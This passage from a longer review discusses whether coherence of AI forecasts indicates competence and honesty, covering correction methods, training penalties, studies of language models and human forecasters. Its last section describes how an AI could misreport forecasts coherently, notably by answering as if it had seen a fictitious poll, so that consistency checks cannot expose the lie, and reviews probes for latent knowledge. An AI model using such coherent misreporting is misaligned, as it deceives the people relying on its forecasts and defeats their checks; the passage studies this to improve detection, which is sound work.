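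The forecasts always became more consistent on the check used to correct them. However, correcting yes/no pairs raised the average violation over all ten checks by half and made the forecasts less accurate. Violations on one check of conditional probabilities rose from 0.062 to 0.131. Correcting with the law of total probability reduced the average violation and improved accuracy. Because the effect depended so much on the check, Paleka and colleagues concluded that the method did not reliably improve accuracy or consistency on checks it hadn't used.

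The explanation is probably similar to the one for projection. The trader's correction guarantees a lower total penalty for each set of forecasts, but ArbitrageForecaster kept only one forecast from each set. If GPT-4o-mini, like GPT-5.1, was worse at negated questions, combining its answers to those questions with its original forecasts could make the original forecasts worse.

### Training on outcomes alone

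A model can also become more coherent when its training rewards only accuracy. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 52,000 questions that another model had written from news articles. A typical question asked who would be confirmed as Ukraine's next prime minister. The model had to give its best guess and the probability that the guess was right. Its reward combined a point for a correct answer with a form of the Brier score. The training also included 2,000 yes/no questions. No part of the training rewarded the model for giving answers that added up.

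Chandak and colleagues then ran the resulting model, OpenForecaster-8B, on Paleka and colleagues' questions about events up to 2028. The average violation fell by 15% on the logarithmic-market measure, from 0.031 to 0.026, but by only 4% on the measure that allows for sampling noise. The paper's main text gives reductions of 44% and 19%, which don't match its detailed results. The model improved most on questions about "A and B", where violations fell by 75%, and on pairs in which one event implies the other, where they fell by 67%. On yes/no pairs, violations rose by 46%.

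One possible reason is that the training mostly rewarded the model for judging its own best guess and gave it little practice at judging whether something would fail to happen. A tester who checked only yes/no pairs would have concluded that training had made the model worse, even though it had made the forecasts more accurate.

Yuan and colleagues' version without the penalty for incoherence fits the same pattern. Training on outcomes reduced its violations by 52% for yes/no pairs, 67% for partitions and 37% for nested chains. Learning to forecast better evidently removes some incoherence, but much remains, and the reduction varies by check.

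### Training on coherence directly

Some incoherence may come from how language models learn. They are first trained to predict text, and Dragonevskiy proves that perfect prediction can lead to inconsistent answers. Suppose one author asserts a claim and another denies it, and the first wrote 60% of the formal texts and 40% of the informal ones. A model that predicts these texts perfectly gives the claim a 60% probability when the question is formal and 40% when it is informal. If the model traded at those probabilities, a bettor could buy a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true for 40 cents and sell it back for 60. More data won't fix this, because the model has already learned the correct frequencies, so the training has to compare its answers to the two wordings.

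Andrews proposes penalties for inconsistency that could supply this missing part. Each comes from a representation theorem, which states that a set of answers satisfies certain rules if and only if some well-defined objective could have produced them. The simplest penalty, from de Finetti's theorem, is the bettor's guaranteed profit per dollar staked.

A second penalty covers choices. Suppose apples cost $1 and loaves $2, and an AI with $10 buys two apples and four loaves, although four apples and two loaves would have cost only $8. When the prices are swapped, it spends $10 on four apples and two loaves, although its first basket would now cost only $8. Both times it passed up the cheaper basket, so if more is always better, no consistent preference can explain both choices. The contradiction disappears if a rejected basket counts as affordable only when it costs less than 80% of the budget,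 so the penalty is 0.2. A third penalty applies to bets and tests whether one set of probabilities and one set of preferences could together explain an AI's choices.

These penalties require no outcomes or human judgments, so a program can generate as many problems as training needs, including problems about events decades away. The penalties shrink gradually as the answers improve, so they can guide training toward better answers, and they cover every implication of the theorem for the questions asked. Andrews suggests wording each problem in several ways, so that the model is also penalized for disagreements between wordings, and having a second model search for problems that the first is likely to fail. Because coherent beliefs can still be wrong, Andrews intends the penalties to supplement other training.

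Forecasters of sales and similar quantities already train models this way. In *CoRe*, Cristian, Harsha and colleagues (2025) trained neural networks to forecast all the series in a hierarchy at once. They added a penalty whenever the last-layer weights for a total differed from the sum of the weights for its parts. If these match exactly, the forecasts add up for any input. They report that the forecasts were at least as accurate as those of existing methods at every level. A language model that answers one question at a time can't have this guarantee, because it has no fixed output for each region or party. It has to learn coherence from examples, and what it learns may not carry over to new kinds of question.

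### Scientist AI

The nonprofit LawZero has a more ambitious plan for Scientist AI, a system that would make predictions without pursuing goals. As Potash describes it, the system would learn to estimate the Bayesian posterior of a statement, which is the statement's probability given all the system's data. Some of these statements would be possible explanations that the data never confirm or refute. The system could answer a question directly or average its answers over possible explanations, and by the law of total probability the two results should agree. Training would penalise inconsistencies between the probabilities of these unobserved statements.

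In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), the system would learn from sources that may be wrong by turning each claim in its training data into a statement that a source made the claim. In Potash's example of the textile plant, the system can treat it as a fact that the Vigoum Gazette reported the plant would stay open. Whether the plant will close and whether the Gazette is a careful source are separate questions without known answers, and the system has to give them probabilities that are consistent with each other and with the reports.

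Any coherent set of probabilities brings Andrews's first penalty to zero, however wrong the probabilities are. Potash notes that only the Bayesian posterior minimises Scientist AI's training objective, so this objective would penalise even coherent probabilities if they didn't fit the data. This claim describes ideal training, however. With enough computation, the system's probabilities for observable statements converge to the correct posterior. For unobservable statements, the system learns only whether the posterior lies inside or outside given ranges.

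### Passing the check without knowing more

A model trained only to be coherent can pass the check by giving uninformative answers. Dragonevskiy observed this in a small Qwen model. The training penalised the guaranteed profit a bettor could make from the model's answers on a statement and its negation, or on the same statement in two question formats. It also rewarded correct answers to some factual questions. On new statements, the median guaranteed profit from bets on a statement and its negation fell from 0.237 to 0.003. But two of the four training runs collapsed, and their models did no better than chance on questions that required chaining several comparisons. In one kind of collapse, the model answered 50% to everything. In the other, it gave extreme answers that agreed with each other but had little to do with the truth.

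Dragonevskiy largely solved the problem by adding a Brier penalty on the statements whose truth was known. Eight of ten runs then met the standard for stability. The models answered 84.8% of new factual questions correctly, compared with 83.2% for models trained only on factual questions, and the median profit from negations stayed near zero. So the penalty for incoherence can be useful alongside training on known facts. But a model trained this way still needs some questions with known answers, which weakens one of the penalty's main attractions.

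Training on one kind of check also helps only partly with others. Dragonevskiy tested a second model family, Phi-3.5, on a phrasing of negation that the training hadn't used. The median profit was 0.005, far below the 0.126 of a comparison model trained without the penalty, but well above the nearly perfect result on the trained phrasing. In the first experiment, training on negations made no clear difference to questions about "A and B".

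Even without such training, a low incoherence score can be misleading. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model was almost perfectly coherent in Dragonevskiy's first tests, but it was also nearly certain of most of its answers. A model that always answers 0% or 100% passes a yes/no pair whenever it recognises that one question negates the other, whether or not it knows the fact.

### Keeping the check informative

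Paleka and colleagues warn that a consistency measure used in training can stop tracking what it was meant to measure. If a model was trained on the same rule that the test uses, a small gap could mean that the model has a good picture of the world or only that it has learned the rule.

Testers should therefore keep some types of constraint out of training, as well as some questions. Yuan and colleagues tested their model on questions it had never seen, but scored it on the same three constraints whose violations the training had penalised. The reductions of 83% to 90% show that the model learned those constraints, but not how coherent it would be on others, such as the law of total probability.

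The constraints reserved for testing also must not follow from the ones used in training. A yes/no pair is a partition with two parts, so pairs are not a new test for a model trained on partitions of every size. A developer could instead train on pairs and nested chains, then test on the law of total probability and on partitions with three or more parts. Anyone who publishes a model's gap should say which constraints the model was trained on.

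Testers should also record the base forecasts before correcting them. Without that record, nobody can tell from the corrected election forecasts that the AI's original answers differed by ten points, and the tester loses a useful warning of error. When the outcomes are known, the tester can also use the base forecasts to check which level was more accurate and whether the correction helped.

The record should include the date, the exact wording, the method of correction, and the AI's reasoning, which a later revision can use.

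## What incoherence shows about competence

When an AI's original forecasts don't add up, we can draw some conclusions about its competence from arithmetic alone. The AI's election forecasts of 20%, 15% and 10% add up to 45%, but its forecast for the total was 35%. The sizes of the errors in the four forecasts must therefore add up to at least ten points, so at least one forecast is off by 2.5 points or more.

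Predd and colleagues proved that for any incoherent set of forecasts, some coherent set would have earned a lower penalty whatever happened. Pruss (2021), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules*, lists the theorem's conditions. The number of possible outcomes must be finite, and the score must be continuous, strictly proper and additive, meaning the total penalty is the sum of the penalties on the separate answers. The Brier score on a list of yes/no questions meets these conditions, so an incoherent AI could always have scored better without learning anything new about the world.

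The theorem compares a forecaster with an improved version of itself, so it doesn't rank two different forecasters. In the 200 elections described earlier, the AI used the polls for each party but always answered 35% for the three together. Suppose a second forecaster ignores the polls and always gives the historical rates, which are 15%, 12.5% and 7.5% for the parties and 35% for the three together. These forecasts add up, but the ones for the parties are off by 5, 2.5 and 2.5 points in every election, and the one for the three together is off by ten points, like the AI's. The incoherent AI gets the better Brier score over the 200 elections.

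The true errors can also be much larger than the gap. If the correct probabilities were 60%, 20%, 10% and 90%, the AI would be 40 points off on the first party and 55 points off on the whole, but the gap would still be ten points. If the four errors are independent and equally large on average, the distance from the nearest coherent set accounts for only a quarter of the total squared error. An error that shifts the sum of the parts and the whole by the same amount adds nothing to that distance. For example, an AI without the news that the first party's leader resigned in disgrace might give that party 20% instead of 5%, and the three parties together 45% instead of 30%. Both answers are 15 points too high, so the error creates no gap.

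Logic therefore allows a coherent forecaster to be worse than an incoherent one. Whether coherent forecasters are usually better is an empirical question.

### Correlations across language models

Paleka and colleagues produced the first systematic evidence on language models. They took 242 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, and 1,000 from a set of 2,621 that a language model had written from news articles. All resolved between May and August 2024, after the models' training data ended. They built forecasters from eight models of that time, with and without step-by-step reasoning, and gave most of them 500 sets of related questions for each of ten checks.

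They then calculated how strongly forecasters' violations correlated with their Brier scores. A positive correlation means that less consistent forecasters were also less accurate. The table gives two correlations for each source of questions, one using the logarithmic-market measure and one using the measure that allows for sampling noise.

| Check | Forecasting sites, market measure | Forecasting sites, noise measure | News, market measure | News, noise measure |
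|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| The same rule with three events | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| P(A and B) lies within its limits | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B but not A) | 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| Yes/no pairs | 0.60 | 0.67 | −0.36 | −0.13 |
| Two wordings of one question | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| One event implies the other | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
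| P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| P(A or B) lies within its limits | 0.14 | 0.24 | −0.24 | −0.31 |
| Law of total probability | 0.20 | 0.77 | −0.11 | 0.06 |
| All ten combined | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.49 | 0.66 |

Only one of the 40 correlations for individual checks exceeds 0.9, and it is probably an overestimate because it is the highest of 40 noisy figures. With at most 16 forecasters (eight models, each run in two ways), a correlation has to reach about 0.50 to be statistically significant. Only the first three checks in the table reach that in all four columns. The fourth check, which is closest to the election example because it divides a broad event into two parts that can't overlap, reaches it in three. Yes/no pairs, the easiest check to run, predicted accuracy on one set of questions but not on the other.

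Paleka and colleagues excluded forecasters that did worse than random guessing. This made their test harder to pass, because very weak forecasters, such as the basic version of Llama 3.1 8B, would have unfairly strengthened the evidence for a correlation. But someone checking forecasts about 2040 can't exclude forecasters this way, because the outcomes aren't known yet.

A good model may be better at everything, including forecasting and logic. Paleka and colleagues therefore also compared the Brier scores with the models' error rates on MMLU, a general knowledge exam for language models. Those correlations were 0.55 for the questions from forecasting sites and 0.38 for the news questions, lower than for the ten checks combined. Consistency may therefore carry some information beyond general ability, though with so few forecasters the differences could be due to chance. Paleka and colleagues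 accept that general ability explains part of the correlation between consistency and accuracy. They also tried to improve GPT-4o-mini's accuracy by making its forecasts consistent, but this didn't work reliably, which suggests that consistency is more a symptom of good forecasting than a cause of it.

### FutureSearch's test of plausibility

The evidence on current systems comes from FutureSearch, a company that builds and sells AI forecasts. Its paper *The best forecasters agree with themselves* compares nine research agents on 1,430 yes/no questions with known outcomes. The agents ran on models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and searched a frozen copy of the web, so they couldn't look up the outcomes. Each forecast took several minutes and cost about a dollar.

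FutureSearch reports that leading agents rarely fail simple logical checks, such as whether the probabilities of an event and its negation sum to 100%. Yuan and colleagues found otherwise for GPT-5.1, which typically missed 100% by 22 points on such pairs. The difference may be partly due to the longer research behind each of FutureSearch's forecasts. FutureSearch looked instead for forecasts that are logically possible but implausible together. In its example, an agent gives an 8% chance that Russia will invade a European country other than Ukraine, and a 7% chance that it will invade Austria. These forecasts break no rule of probability, but they imply that if Russia invades any such country, there is at least an 87.5% chance that it will invade Austria.

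A reviewing model reads an agent's forecasts on related questions and changes them to resolve any conflicts. The agent's inconsistency score is how far the reviewer moves each forecast on average, in percentage points.

Across the nine agents, the rank correlation between consistency and accuracy was 0.85, close to the 0.91 that Andrews and Sarkar found for stock forecasts. The most accurate agent, built on Claude Opus 5, needed the smallest changes to make its forecasts add up, at 0.96 points per question, while the least accurate, built on Claude Sonnet 5, needed the largest, at 2.04 points.

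Much of that 0.85 rank correlation comes from the first and last of the nine agents, which hold the same places on both lists. Among the other seven, the correlation is 0.68, and two random orderings of seven agents would correlate that strongly about one time in 18. Several of the agents are also variants of one another, including two configurations of Claude Opus 4.8, so the nine are not fully independent. However, the middle agents' Brier scores are so close that even a perfect measure of forecasting skill might not reproduce their order.

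Consistency statistically separated 26 of the 36 pairs of agents, while the Brier score separated 22. This shows that the consistency measure is more precise, but not that it measures accuracy. The average length of the agents' answers might separate all 36 pairs without showing which agent forecasts best. There is some support for consistency in its agreement with the Brier score at the top of the ranking, where both measures separate the Claude Opus 5 agent from all the others. Both also put the Claude Sonnet 5 agent last, but the Brier scores of the bottom two agents are too close to separate them.

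A more serious difficulty is that the reviewer needs to know something about the world. Noticing the conflict over Austria takes no forecasting talent, as FutureSearch argues, but choosing how to fix it does. An agent could make the two forecasts compatible by raising the first to 40%, and only someone who knows that a Russian invasion of Austria is very unlikely would lower the second instead. If the reviewer is a good forecaster, it will change poor forecasts more than good ones, and the inconsistency score will partly measure how far each agent's forecasts are from the reviewer's own. FutureSearch could test for this by having the same reviewer revise each forecast without seeing the related ones. If the sizes of those changes ranked the agents equally well, comparing related questions would add little.

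The same doubt applies to the repaired forecasts. They had better Brier scores than the originals for all nine agents, with gains from 0.0003 to 0.0031, four of them statistically significant. The gain averaged 0.0048 on the forecasts that the reviewer changed. FutureSearch's *The shared world model behind every forecast* says that most questions on the benchmark have no related questions, so their forecasts stay the same. The repair costs only a few dollars per benchmark run, compared with a few thousand for the research, so it's worth doing whatever the reason it works. But what consistency shows about competence depends on that reason. In Yuan and colleagues' experiment, a reviser that read repeated forecasts of one question improved accuracy nearly as much as one that read forecasts on related questions, so most of the benefit there came from having a trained reviser reconsider the forecast.

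FutureSearch also found that the least consistent agents gained the most from repair, with a rank correlation of about 0.8. This is partly automatic, since an agent can't gain much if repair hardly changes its forecasts.

### Weighting people by their coherence

Researchers used coherence to find good human forecasters for years before anyone tried it on language models. The usual method replaces each person's answers with the nearest coherent set, measures the distance d between the two sets, and averages everyone's forecasts, giving less weight to people with a larger d. One common weight is e^(−βd), where a larger β penalizes incoherence more. Someone who gives 50% to each of four possibilities, exactly one of which must be true, has d = 0.5. With β = 5, that person gets about 8% of the weight of someone whose answers add up.

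*Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts from Incoherent and Abstaining Experts* (Predd et al., 2008) presents a way to combine forecasts from experts who are incoherent or answer only some of the questions, and reports gains over rival methods on real forecasts. *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment* (Wang et al., 2011) uses nearly half a million estimates about the 2008 US presidential election from some 16,000 people, and reports that giving more weight to the people judged more credible significantly improved accuracy. *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts* (Karvetski et al., 2013) reports that coherence weighting improved on a simple average by up to 30%.

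That 30% combines two effects, because the method both corrects each person's answers and gives more weight to people whose answers are more coherent. In *The Wisdom of the Coherent*, Collins, Mandel and colleagues separated them by correcting everyone's answers first and then comparing weighted with unweighted averages. In the data from Karvetski and colleagues, 58 students had judged statements on 60 topics, such as whether Neil Armstrong was the first man on the moon, whether Buzz Aldrin was, and whether it was one or the other. Weighting by coherence reduced the average error by up to 21.4%. In another set of experiments, 2,858 people calculated probabilities from statistics about two species of turtle, and weighting reduced the average error by up to 38.0%.

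These are the best results among many combinations of group size and weighting formula, and weighting doesn't always help. In one experiment, 50 British intelligence analysts estimated the probability that a stranger belonged to each of four fictional tribes. Their four answers summed to 154% on average in one group and 177% in the other. Correcting the answers to sum to 100% reduced their average error from 23 percentage points to 15. Weighting the corrected answers by coherence did slightly worse than a simple average. Correcting randomly generated numbers in the same way reduced their average error from 33 points to 21, about the same proportion, so a large improvement after reconciliation doesn't show that the forecaster knew anything.

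Collins and colleagues propose two ways in which coherence can indicate accuracy. In the turtle problems, the right answer comes from the rules of probability, so someone who applies them correctly is both coherent and accurate. Coherence can also be a sign of knowledge. In the moon example, someone who knows the answer gives 100% to Armstrong, 0% to Aldrin and 100% to one or the other, and these numbers add up even if the person never thinks about probability.

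That sign was clearest when the students answered questions on every other topic before returning to the same one. When the related statements were side by side, people who didn't know the answer could still make their numbers add up. This is also a reason to ask an AI related questions in separate sessions.

Coherence on some topics was also a poor predictor of accuracy on others. When Collins and colleagues weighted the students by their coherence on the other 59 topics, accuracy improved only slightly in the spaced version and almost not at all in the grouped one. An AI's coherence on stock returns may likewise be a poor predictor of its accuracy on elections.

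Some people were coherent but inaccurate, either because they were certain of a wrong answer or because they used 50% to mean "I don't know". Answering 50% to both halves of a yes/no pair is always coherent, since the two add up to 100%. Four participants in the turtle experiments answered 50% to everything. Their answers happened to satisfy the constraints, so the strictest weighting formulas gave them a lot of influence. Adding more people to the group then sometimes made the average worse, because it raised the chance of including one of the four. Collins and colleagues note that leaving yes/no pairs out of the coherence score had improved accuracy in the earlier work, and testers of AI systems have the same reason to leave them out.

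### A common cause

Some earlier studies of people found no link between coherence and accuracy. In one, the correlation was −0.06 among 125 economists who estimated risks related to prostate cancer. Zhu, Newall and colleagues (2022), in *Clarifying the relationship between coherence and accuracy in probability judgments*, calculated that this study would have had only about a 21% chance of detecting a link that their model predicted.

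They also found that measuring coherence and accuracy on the same answers can create a false link between the two. An answer that is far off tends to lower both scores, so noise alone makes them correlate. In a simulation of an older study of snooker forecasts, random answers still produced correlations of 0.19 and 0.24 on two of the three measures.

To avoid this, Zhu and colleagues measured coherence on one set of questions and accuracy on another. They asked 45 poker novices, 37 occasional players and 186 experts how often various three-card combinations would appear in 1,000 deals, along with equivalent questions about coloured balls in an urn. Each group yielded 30 correlations between coherence and accuracy. Of these, 25 were significantly positive for the novices, 16 for the occasional players and 27 for the experts, and none was significantly negative.

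In the studies of language models, Paleka and colleagues built their checks from the same questions they used for the Brier scores, and FutureSearch took both measures from the same forecasts. With hundreds of questions, chance errors mostly average out, so this overlap can't explain large differences between models. It could matter more for FutureSearch's middle agents, which differ very little. A tester can avoid the problem by splitting the questions in half by topic and using one half for each measure.

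The poker experts were more coherent and more accurate than the other groups. But experience can't be the whole explanation for the link between coherence and accuracy, because the link also held among novices, and people did as well with the unfamiliar urn as with the cards. Zhu and colleagues think mental capacity or effort drives both. They model the results with the Bayesian Sampler, in which people who imagine more cases have smaller errors and smaller gaps.

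Better information can make a forecaster more accurate without making it more coherent. Zhu and colleagues cite a study in which more expert doctors were more accurate than less expert ones but no more coherent. Their model can produce this result if expertise corrects the underlying probabilities without adding to the number of imagined cases. An AI with more recent training data or a better search engine could gain accuracy in the same way, and a coherence check would not detect the improvement. Paleka and colleagues note, in discussing their own results, that a stronger model can have a worse Brier score if its training data ended earlier.

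### Ranking models

The evidence supports using coherence to tell clearly weak forecasters from clearly strong ones. In all three comparisons of language models, one on stocks, one on news and prediction-market questions, and one on FutureSearch's benchmark, more coherent models tended to forecast better. A model with large, persistent gaps on a subject is a poor choice for forecasting it if a more coherent model is available.

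The case for judging competence by coherence is weaker when models are close in accuracy, which is also when a substitute for outcomes would be most useful. Detecting a difference in Brier scores that is half as large takes four times as many questions. With 1,430 questions, FutureSearch couldn't separate four agents whose scores were within 0.004 of each other. Coherence can rank models with less statistical uncertainty from the same number of questions, but nobody has shown that such small differences in coherence match differences in accuracy.

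Coherence checks also stop being useful once every model passes. Three models with gaps near zero may still differ widely in accuracy, and the tester needs outcomes or harder constraints to rank them. FutureSearch's move from checking logic to checking plausibility is one response, but it relies on the reviewer's judgment.

A developer who has resolved questions on the relevant subject can first check whether coherence and accuracy agree there, as they did in the stock experiment. If they do, the developer can use coherence to compare new versions more quickly.

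### Flagging single answers

For individual forecasts, a large gap is a good reason to recheck, since Potash found that larger gaps went with larger errors within every model. The recheck has to cover the whole set, because the gap doesn't show which forecast is wrong.

A small gap is much weaker evidence that a forecast is sound, because mistaken beliefs usually affect several answers at once. A single outdated fact can produce a consistent but wrong set of forecasts without any effort, as with the party leader who resigned. FutureSearch argues instead that producing such a set "takes effort", since every answer has to be defensible on its own and all of them have to be wrong in a coordinated direction.

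Checking a forecast against the forecaster's reasons can catch some errors that checking the arithmetic can't. In *Argumentatively Coherent Judgmental Forecasting*, Gorur, Rago and Toni (2025) compared each forecast with the forecaster's own view of the arguments for and against it. For example, an 85% forecast conflicts with the forecaster's reasoning if they accept the argument against the event and reject the argument for it. Removing such forecasts improved accuracy for both people and language models. This check needs only one forecast, so it also works on questions that have no parts.

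### Trusting forecasts decades ahead

Coherence is most tempting as a guide for forecasts about the distant future, whose accuracy nobody can measure yet. Ten-year forecasts can't be backtested either, because every current model was trained on text about the past ten years. FutureSearch points out that its measure works equally well on questions about the next 30 days and the next 30 years, but adds that it wouldn't trust any single number over a decade.

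The evidence linking coherence to accuracy covers periods much shorter than 30 years. The questions in FutureSearch's and Paleka and colleagues' comparisons resolved within weeks or months, and the stock forecasts with known outcomes covered a single day. Over such periods, a careful forecaster can often find the relevant facts, so carelessness causes many of the errors as well as gaps. Over 30 years, more of the error probably comes from assumptions about technology or politics that a model applies to every question, which don't cause gaps. For example, one AI might give fusion power a 5% chance of supplying a tenth of the world's electricity by 2055 and another might give it 60%, yet both could be coherent across every country and every year until then.

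A planner can reject or repair an incoherent set of forecasts about 2055 today, because at least one of them must be wrong. Coherence is only a minimum requirement, so a set that meets it may still contain errors. To learn more about how far ahead coherence remains a sign of accuracy, testers could group resolved questions by how long they took to resolve, say one month, six months and two years, and check whether the correlation between coherence and accuracy weakens as the period grows.

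## What incoherence shows about honesty

A forecast can be honest and wrong. If an AI believes that the three regional parties have a 35% chance of supplying the next prime minister and says so, it is being honest, even if every informed observer would say 60%. If it believes 45% but says 35%, it is being dishonest, even if 35% is closer to the truth. Testing honesty therefore requires knowing what the AI believes as well as what it says. Competence is easier to test because the outcome eventually becomes public. Nobody can look up a belief, and checking whether forecasts add up only compares statements with other statements.

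Lying usually also requires intent. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines lying as making a statement that differs from one's belief, intending the listener to accept it as true. An AI that accidentally misplaces a decimal point has misreported its belief but hasn't lied.

### Whether a language model has beliefs to report

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) argue that a language model could have beliefs even if all it does is predict the next word. They think researchers who doubt this confuse what training rewards with how the model achieves it. Evolution selected for leaving descendants, not for holding true beliefs, yet people track the truth about many things because doing so helped our ancestors reproduce. A model might likewise keep track of which sentences are true because that helps it predict text. They leave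 open whether any model does.

They also explain why the usual ways of drawing out a person's beliefs fail with language models. An experimenter can offer someone a choice between a dollar if one event happens and a dollar if another does, or can pay for forecasts according to their Brier scores. A language model can't receive the money and may not be motivated by it. A forecaster gets the best expected Brier score by stating its real probability, but promising to pay a model by its score doesn't ensure that the model will state that probability.

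Herrmann and Levinstein therefore propose looking inside the model for something that works like a belief. They set four standards for it, each of which can be met to a greater or lesser degree. It should be accurate on subjects the model should have learned. It should be coherent, which includes staying the same when the wording changes. It should take the same form across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers. And it should help determine what the model writes.

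What a gap shows about honesty depends on which view of belief is right. If models have no beliefs, they can't be honest or dishonest, and the gap shows only that at least one forecast is wrong. If beliefs are internal states of the kind Herrmann and Levinstein describe, the forecasts are indirect evidence about them, because an AI could report coherent beliefs inaccurately or give coherent forecasts that differ from what it believes.

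Ren and colleagues take a third approach and define a model's belief as the answer it gives when nothing pushes it to lie, provided that it gives the same answer when asked again and consistent answers to related questions. If these neutral answers conflict, the researchers record "no belief" and don't count any of the model's answers on the subject as lies. On this definition, an AI whose neutral forecasts don't add up hasn't been shown to lie, because it hasn't been shown to hold a belief it could lie about.

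An experiment by Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, shows how easily an AI that has no belief can seem to have a changing one. He told two open-weight models to choose one of ten options secretly and reply only "DONE". When he later asked which option they had chosen, the answers were spread across all ten and changed each time he asked. Every run had an identical transcript up to that question, so no choice could have existed beforehand. When the prompt instead told the model that its secret choice was number 8, the model put about 99.9% of its probability on 8, and its answers almost stopped changing. An AI that gives 45% by one route and 35% by another may similarly be working out a new estimate each time.

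The tester should also keep the AI in one role throughout, as Andrews recommends, because it isn't clear that probabilities given in different roles should agree. If an AI gives a probability of 45% as a party's campaign adviser and 35% as a neutral analyst, the difference may reflect only the roles.

### Why a liar might be inconsistent

In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) suggested that consistency tests could detect lies, assuming that it is easier to give consistent answers when telling the truth. They didn't test this. They mainly wanted to find mistakes in models that outperform people, because nobody can grade those models' individual decisions.

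The assumption is plausible because a lie has to stay consistent across many separate questions. Suppose an AI wants to hide how likely it thinks a regional prime minister is. It can understate its answer about the three parties together, but the tester can also ask, in fresh sessions, about each party, the prime minister's likely age, or the chance that some other party takes office. With ten parties, there are 1,022 groups of parties to ask about. An honest AI can answer every question from the same belief, but a dishonest one has to distort each related answer by the right amount without seeing the others, even when a question's relevance is easy to miss.

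The best argument for using the check as a test of honesty is that a model would struggle to keep its lies consistent across separate sessions, but this assumes that coherent lying is complicated. Human accomplices in separate rooms may improvise different stories, whereas sessions of the same model share the same weights, so if a simple rule produces coherent lies, every session can follow it without communicating.

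### Misreports that add up

Suppose the AI believes the parties have chances of 20%, 15% and 10%, and therefore 45% together. The table shows four ways to make a regional prime minister seem less likely.

| | First party | Second party | Third party | Any of the three | None of the three | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | 20% | 15% | 10% | 45% | 55% | 0 |
| Understate only the whole | 20% | 15% | 10% | 25% | 55% | +20 |
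| Halve all four probabilities | 10% | 7.5% | 5% | 22.5% | 55% | 0 |
| Halve the odds of all four | 11.1% | 8.1% | 5.3% | 29.0% | 55% | −4.5 |
| Pretend to have seen a bad poll | 12.9% | 9.7% | 6.5% | 29.0% | 71.0% | 0 |

If the AI understates only the whole, it leaves a gap of 20 points, which is easy to find, but if it halves all four probabilities, there is no gap. The tester can still catch the understatement by asking for the chance that none of the three parties supplies the prime minister. If the AI answers honestly, with 55%, its answers for "any" and "none" sum to 77.5% instead of 100%.

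Halving the odds turns a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, into odds of 1 to 8. The parts then sum to 4.5 points less than the whole. If each answer varies between sessions with a standard deviation of three points, as in the earlier example, the gap has a standard deviation of six points, and the tester would have to ask each question 16 times for a 4.5-point gap to reach three standard deviations. The question about "none" is much more revealing here too, because an honest answer of 55% leaves a shortfall of 16 points.

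No further question about the election would expose the misreport in the last row. The AI answers as though it had seen a poll that was half as likely to appear if one of the three parties was going to win. By Bayes's rule, it halves the weight of those three outcomes, leaves the others unchanged, and rescales all the weights to sum to 100%. (The row adds up exactly before rounding.) The result is a probability distribution, so it passes every test of coherence. The AI can also follow this rule easily in any session, because it only has to forecast as if it had seen that poll.

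To expose a lie like this, the tester has to check it against something outside the forecasts. When asked for its reasons, the AI may have to invent a poll, and the tester can look for that poll. Over many elections, the regional parties would also win more often than the AI predicted. Fluri and colleagues warn that even a future model that passes simple consistency checks shouldn't be trusted absolutely.

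### Looking for consistent answers inside the model

If an AI's statements can be coherent and false, its real estimate may still exist in its internal activity. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to find such estimates using consistency alone. They completed each yes/no question with "Yes" and then with "No", and recorded the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it reads the text. They then trained a small program, called a probe, to turn the activations into p⁺, the probability that the "Yes" version is true, and p⁻, the probability that the "No" version is true. The probe never saw a correct answer. Its training minimised the average over all questions of:

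(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + (the smaller of p⁺ and p⁻)²

The first term penalises yes and no probabilities that don't sum to 100%, and the second stops the probe from assigning 50% to everything. Burns and colleagues reasoned that truth has this structure and that few other features of a model would.

The first results were encouraging. Across five models, the probe averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after a correction for bias towards one response. In another experiment, Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions before each new one to make wrong answers more likely. Most models were robust to this, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The probe's accuracy on UnifiedQA stayed high, at 83.8%, so the activations still contained information that the model's answers no longer reflected.

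Farquhar, Varma and colleagues showed in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that the formula doesn't distinguish knowledge from anything else that has two values. Suppose p⁺ is 1 and p⁻ is 0 when a question has some yes/no property, such as containing the letter q, and the reverse when it doesn't. Both terms are then zero for every question, which is the best possible score.

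The researchers found the same problem in practice. They asked a 70-billion-parameter model whether film reviews were positive and randomly added "Banana" or "Shed" to each prompt. Many of the probes learned to detect the added word, and their accuracy on the reviews fell to chance. When the prompt instead included the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes predicted her opinion. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), which builds on the original method, acknowledges that the most prominent feature left after normalising the activations may not be knowledge.

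Herrmann and Levinstein conclude that coherence is too weak to identify a belief, because too many other things are coherent. For example, "most Westerners believe this" behaves much like "this is true" when a tester looks only at logical relations. Likewise, an AI's stated forecasts can add up to 100% whether they reflect what the AI believes, what its user hopes, or what a party's press office would say.

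### Most gaps have innocent causes

Failing the check is also weak evidence of dishonesty, because honest forecasters often fail it. Fluri and colleagues found that rotating or mirroring a chess position could change a superhuman engine's estimate of a player's winning chances by up to 69%, although the position was equivalent and the engine had no reason to mislead anyone. Dragonevskiy proved that language models can contradict themselves simply because they learned from authors who disagreed.

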